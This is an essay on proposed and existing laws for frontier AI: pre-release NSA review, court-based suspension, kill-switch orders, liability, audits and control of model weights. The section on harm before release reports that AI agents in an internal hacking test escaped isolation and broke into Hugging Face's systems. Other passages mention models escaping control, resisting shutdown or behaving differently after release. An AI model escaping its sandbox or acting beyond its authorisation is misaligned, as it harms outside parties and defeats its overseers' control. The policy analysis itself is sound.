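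Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November to make review compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, access to a model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help somebody make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

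Gottheimer argues that outside testing companies lack the staff and security clearances to replace government reviewers. He told New Jersey 101.5 that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation" (*NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*).

If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The drug law of 1938 similarly let a company start selling a medicine if the FDA did not act in time, until Congress removed the time limit in 1962. A deadline prevents a slow agency from blocking a model indefinitely, but it makes the public bear the risk when the agency has too few staff. If the NSA could review six models in 60 days and developers submitted ten, they could release four without a finished review. Without the deadline, all ten would eventually get a review, but users would wait longer for the useful ones. Hiring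 more reviewers, as the FDA did with the fees it began collecting in 1992, would reduce both problems.

The delay also depends on what counts as a substantial modification. A developer that updates its model every month could spend the whole year under review if each update qualified. If few updates qualified, a developer could get a modest model through review and add dangerous abilities later in small steps. The Commerce Department, which would write the rules, would also have to decide whether the review period pauses while the NSA waits for missing information.

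Review of this kind suits harm that nobody could pay for, trace or undo, because it doesn't depend on finding the responsible company afterwards. But its value depends on how well reviewers can recognise a dangerous model. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think nobody can yet do this reliably. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they warn that case-by-case approval could let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Their objection is strongest for models that might behave differently after release. It is weaker for hacking, because reviewers can test how far a model gets when it attacks a copy of a real network. The bill's list of dangers covers hacking but leaves out models that escape human control.

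### Proof that disaster is near

Anthropic's draft bill sets a much stricter test for the government. The Commerce Department could stop a model's release or use only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, and that it would cause either losses above $1 billion or more than 50 deaths and serious injuries. The disaster would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

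The bill would also give the Commerce Department more information. Outside evaluators would regularly review each large developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. In The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a company spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". Requiring officials to convince a judge protects developers from decisions based on weak evidence or political motives, and a narrow list of dangers lets companies predict when the government might intervene.

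An imminence test works poorly when there is a small chance of an enormous loss. If a model would bring $1 billion of benefit and a disaster would cost $100 billion, a reviewer should refuse release once the chance of disaster passes about 1 percent. A judge who asked whether disaster was likely would probably allow a model with a 5 percent chance, although releasing it would lose about $4 billion on average. Past incidents would not help the government much, because none has come close to $1 billion in damage. The department would have to rely on test results and the evaluators' interpretation of them.

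*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could then challenge the decision in federal court. The model would stay off the market during the case, whereas under Anthropic's draft it would stay available until the judge ruled, unless the judge granted a temporary order. As of September, the senators had published no text and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests.

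The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, would let the Commerce Secretary act without going to a judge first. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This is faster than Anthropic's procedure but also requires the danger to be near. Either power could stop a disaster that officials see coming, but neither would do much about a fault that nobody had found.

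Anthropic's position has varied. In June the company proposed that an agency be able to block or withdraw any model posing unacceptable risk, without the draft bill's narrow thresholds, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that they should pass technical tests under an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA relied heavily on manufacturers to certify their own designs, and an AI regulator short of experts would face the same pressure to rely on developers.

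Amodei (2026) returned to a broader approach on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He now wants the government to be able to block models that are too capable for their developers' safeguards, even if no disaster is imminent. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, agreed with much of the essay but pointed out that Anthropic had so far backed only one federal bill, which did little of what the essay describes. He suggested writing a strong bill and asking Anthropic to support or oppose it in public, which would test the company's intentions better than another essay.

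Other critics think Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic too much. Hot Air's hostile opinion piece *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that auditors with ties to Anthropic would end up controlling its rivals. It also reprints the complaint that the draft bill defines a frontier model by 10^25 calculations in training, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. That threshold would cover many models besides the leading ones. But Anthropic's June framework applied only to developers that also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If the draft keeps that condition, the low threshold would affect few small companies. The worry about auditors is harder to answer, because many people with the necessary skills have worked for the companies they would examine.

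### Shutdown after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act would apply later than any of these powers. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would set a safety standard by requiring companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems. Companies would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other officials. Lieu wants the bill to pass before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January.

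A company that defied an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A system earning that minimum brings in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be more than 14 times its revenue. A company earning $100 million a day from a system ($36.5 billion a year) could pay the fine and keep operating. The department would then need a court to enforce the order.

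The revenue test could also leave out new models. A model released in March has no revenue from the previous year, yet people know least about its faults in its first months. If the law treated a long-running service such as ChatGPT as the system, it would cover a new model inside that service from the first day, but it still would not cover a new company's first product.

A shutdown order does not depend on the developer's ability to pay, and it works well against harm that builds up while the developer still runs the model on its own servers. It does little against harm that happens all at once. It also depends on somebody noticing the problem, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to record what its agent had done to the Medicare portal. Turning off a model would also harm the hospitals and businesses that rely on it, which may be why the bill also allows a slowdown.

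### Liability for agents and software

Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Like a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, it would create a right to sue both developers and operators over hacking by AI agents. A clear rule about who pays would strengthen the incentive to take care even if few victims sued. It would also cover people who have no contract with the company, whom its terms of service neither protect nor bind.

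The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further in one respect by imposing strict liability. The claimant must still show that a product, now including software, was defective and caused the harm. To help claimants trace harm through an opaque system, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

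The directive is narrower in other ways. It compensates individual people for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they do not use only for work. A company could not claim under it if an agent wrecked its servers. The directive exempts free software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity. It also exempts products placed on the market before 9 December 2026, which remain under the older rules.

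Neither law lets anyone stop a release, and neither does much about a loss larger than the developer and its insurers can cover. Amodei wants ordinary liability to continue alongside regulation and says, as Shavell does, that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei would base liability on failure to take reasonable care, whereas the European rule applies without fault. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability should remain but thinks it is not enough on its own.

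### Audits and public reports

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the best-known American law aimed at frontier models. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but no official can refuse a release. New York and Illinois (SB 315) have since passed similar laws.

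*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) explains that California's SB 53 relies on companies' technical knowledge but gives government bodies ways to check their claims. Supporters see this as a way to gather evidence before deciding on stricter rules. AI changes so fast that a detailed rule may soon be useless, but waiting may leave people exposed. Two contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, though the report also calls for the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

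Sceptics expect companies to treat the reports as paperwork. thezvi says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate one for its real decisions, and thinks other developers could game the reports more thoroughly. The FRONTIER Act tries to reduce this risk through independent audits, and gives larger developers more duties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors want to cover a handful of large developers and spare start-ups the cost. Auditors may still go easy on clients that can replace them.

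The main dispute about the FRONTIER Act is over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding substantive duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. An earlier draft, described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, had the same aim, and one of its sponsors argued that fifty different sets of rules would help China. Trahan now wants to keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes, and that she also wants audits of AI systems that help build their successors. By 19 November she had published an outline of the new version but no bill text.

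Disclosure and audits help most with harm that is hard to trace, because they leave a record. They can also show officials that a developer is risking damage it could never pay for. Someone else needs the power to act on the findings. If an audit found a fault that could cause an irreversible accident, California could publicise it, but the developer could still release the model.

### Harm that comes before release

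The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 involved no model release. OpenAI was running an internal test that prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking, and the agents broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported the same month that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part.

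METR had warned of the general problem eighteen months earlier in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), which argues that powerful AI systems differ from ordinary products because a developer's own use of them may be dangerous. A medicine does little damage in a laboratory, but an AI model can act on the outside world through an internet connection during a test. A review that begins when the developer wants to sell the model comes too late to prevent such damage.

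The American AI Security Act would not have required anyone to examine the OpenAI test. The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the breach either, although Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a model's weaknesses. The exclusion is sensible because companies should not have to report every alarming result inside a sealed test. Congress could keep it and still require a report whenever a test affects somebody outside the company.

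The EU directive probably does not cover such a case either, because the developer had not placed the model on the market. Hugging Face might have been able to sue under the CLAIM Act. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers internal use, but the Secretary would have needed to know about the danger in time. An order issued on 20 July would have come a week after the attack ended.

To prevent the breach, a rule would have had to apply by the time the agents got access to the outside world. Amodei now proposes risk assessments before a developer trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, and a power to block either step. Before training, there is no finished model to test, but a reviewer can check how well the developer isolates its tests and protects its systems, then require another decision when the model first gets internet access. Each approval would use evidence that did not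 exist at the previous one, but would also add to the delay.

Amodei would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. If a company produced a new model every six months, a 90-day wait would take up about half the time that each model was its best one for research. Developers could keep using older models in the meantime. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the waits are too short and says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically.

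Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until Congress had set up a federal agency to protect the public. The bill's definition of superintelligence refers to speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and resisting shutdown, among other things. If any one of these were enough, the ban would cover some existing models. A ban makes sense when a disaster would be irreversible and no test can identify the dangerous models. But it gives up the benefits of every model it covers, and Amodei argues that authoritarian governments would build the technology first.

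Courts could also try to stop development under existing law. In November a group of nonprofits sued five large AI companies in San Francisco, claiming that they create a public nuisance and break California's law on unfair business practices. Florida has a pending motion to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states have sued OpenAI and want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models share human values. As with the neighbours of the ferocious dogs, the people who want the activity stopped carry the burden of proof. The companies' leaders have made that burden easier to meet by warning publicly about the destruction of civilisation, and the nonprofits quote those warnings in their complaint. But a judge would still have to decide what safe development requires, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

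### Weights that nobody can call back

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw the model, change it or cut off a dangerous user. If it publishes the weights, people can copy them onto their own computers within hours, and ordering the developer to withdraw the model won't remove those copies. Users can also retrain the model to strip out its safeguards. Theft of the weights creates the same problems, so a rule about release also needs a security standard.

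A hypothetical developer could create $2 billion of benefit by offering a model through its own servers, or $3 billion by publishing the weights. There is a 1 percent chance that the model has a hidden ability that criminals would use to do $50 billion of damage a year.

| | Withdrawal possible after one month | Weights public, damage lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Damage if the ability exists | $4.2 billion | $500 billion |
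| Expected damage | $0.04 billion | $5 billion |
| Benefit | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Expected net result | about +$2 billion | −$2 billion |

The developer should therefore start by keeping the weights to itself. If a year of ordinary use lowered the chance of a hidden danger to 0.1 percent, the expected damage from publication would fall to $0.5 billion. Publication would then be worthwhile, because the extra benefit is $1 billion. But ordinary use cannot reveal what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, so somebody would also have to test it without them. A law that requires review before a model's release could require a second review before a developer publishes the weights of a model it already offers.

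Shutdown powers and emergency orders have almost no effect once a model's weights are public. Lawsuits are a weak substitute, since the person who misused a downloaded copy may be impossible to find. A developer that expected to be liable for such misuse would have a reason to hold the weights back, but damages beyond what it could pay would not strengthen that reason.

The United States already requires permission for some transfers of model weights. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Mills calls this the first use of export controls directly on model weights. The licences are a form of prior approval, but they control who may receive a model abroad and do not address release to Americans.

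American law also has little power over developers in China. Hot Air notes that Chinese companies published the weights of leading models almost every month in 2026. One of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November and scored within a point of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Critics of approval rules conclude that holding back American models would only give the market to Chinese ones. That goes too far, because an American model that was well ahead could still do damage that the Chinese models could not. But the argument gets stronger as the gap closes, since a 60-day delay prevents less harm if an equally capable model is already free to download.

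Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would instead restrict users. It would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that depends on them. This might protect the agencies, but a criminal could still download and run the same models.
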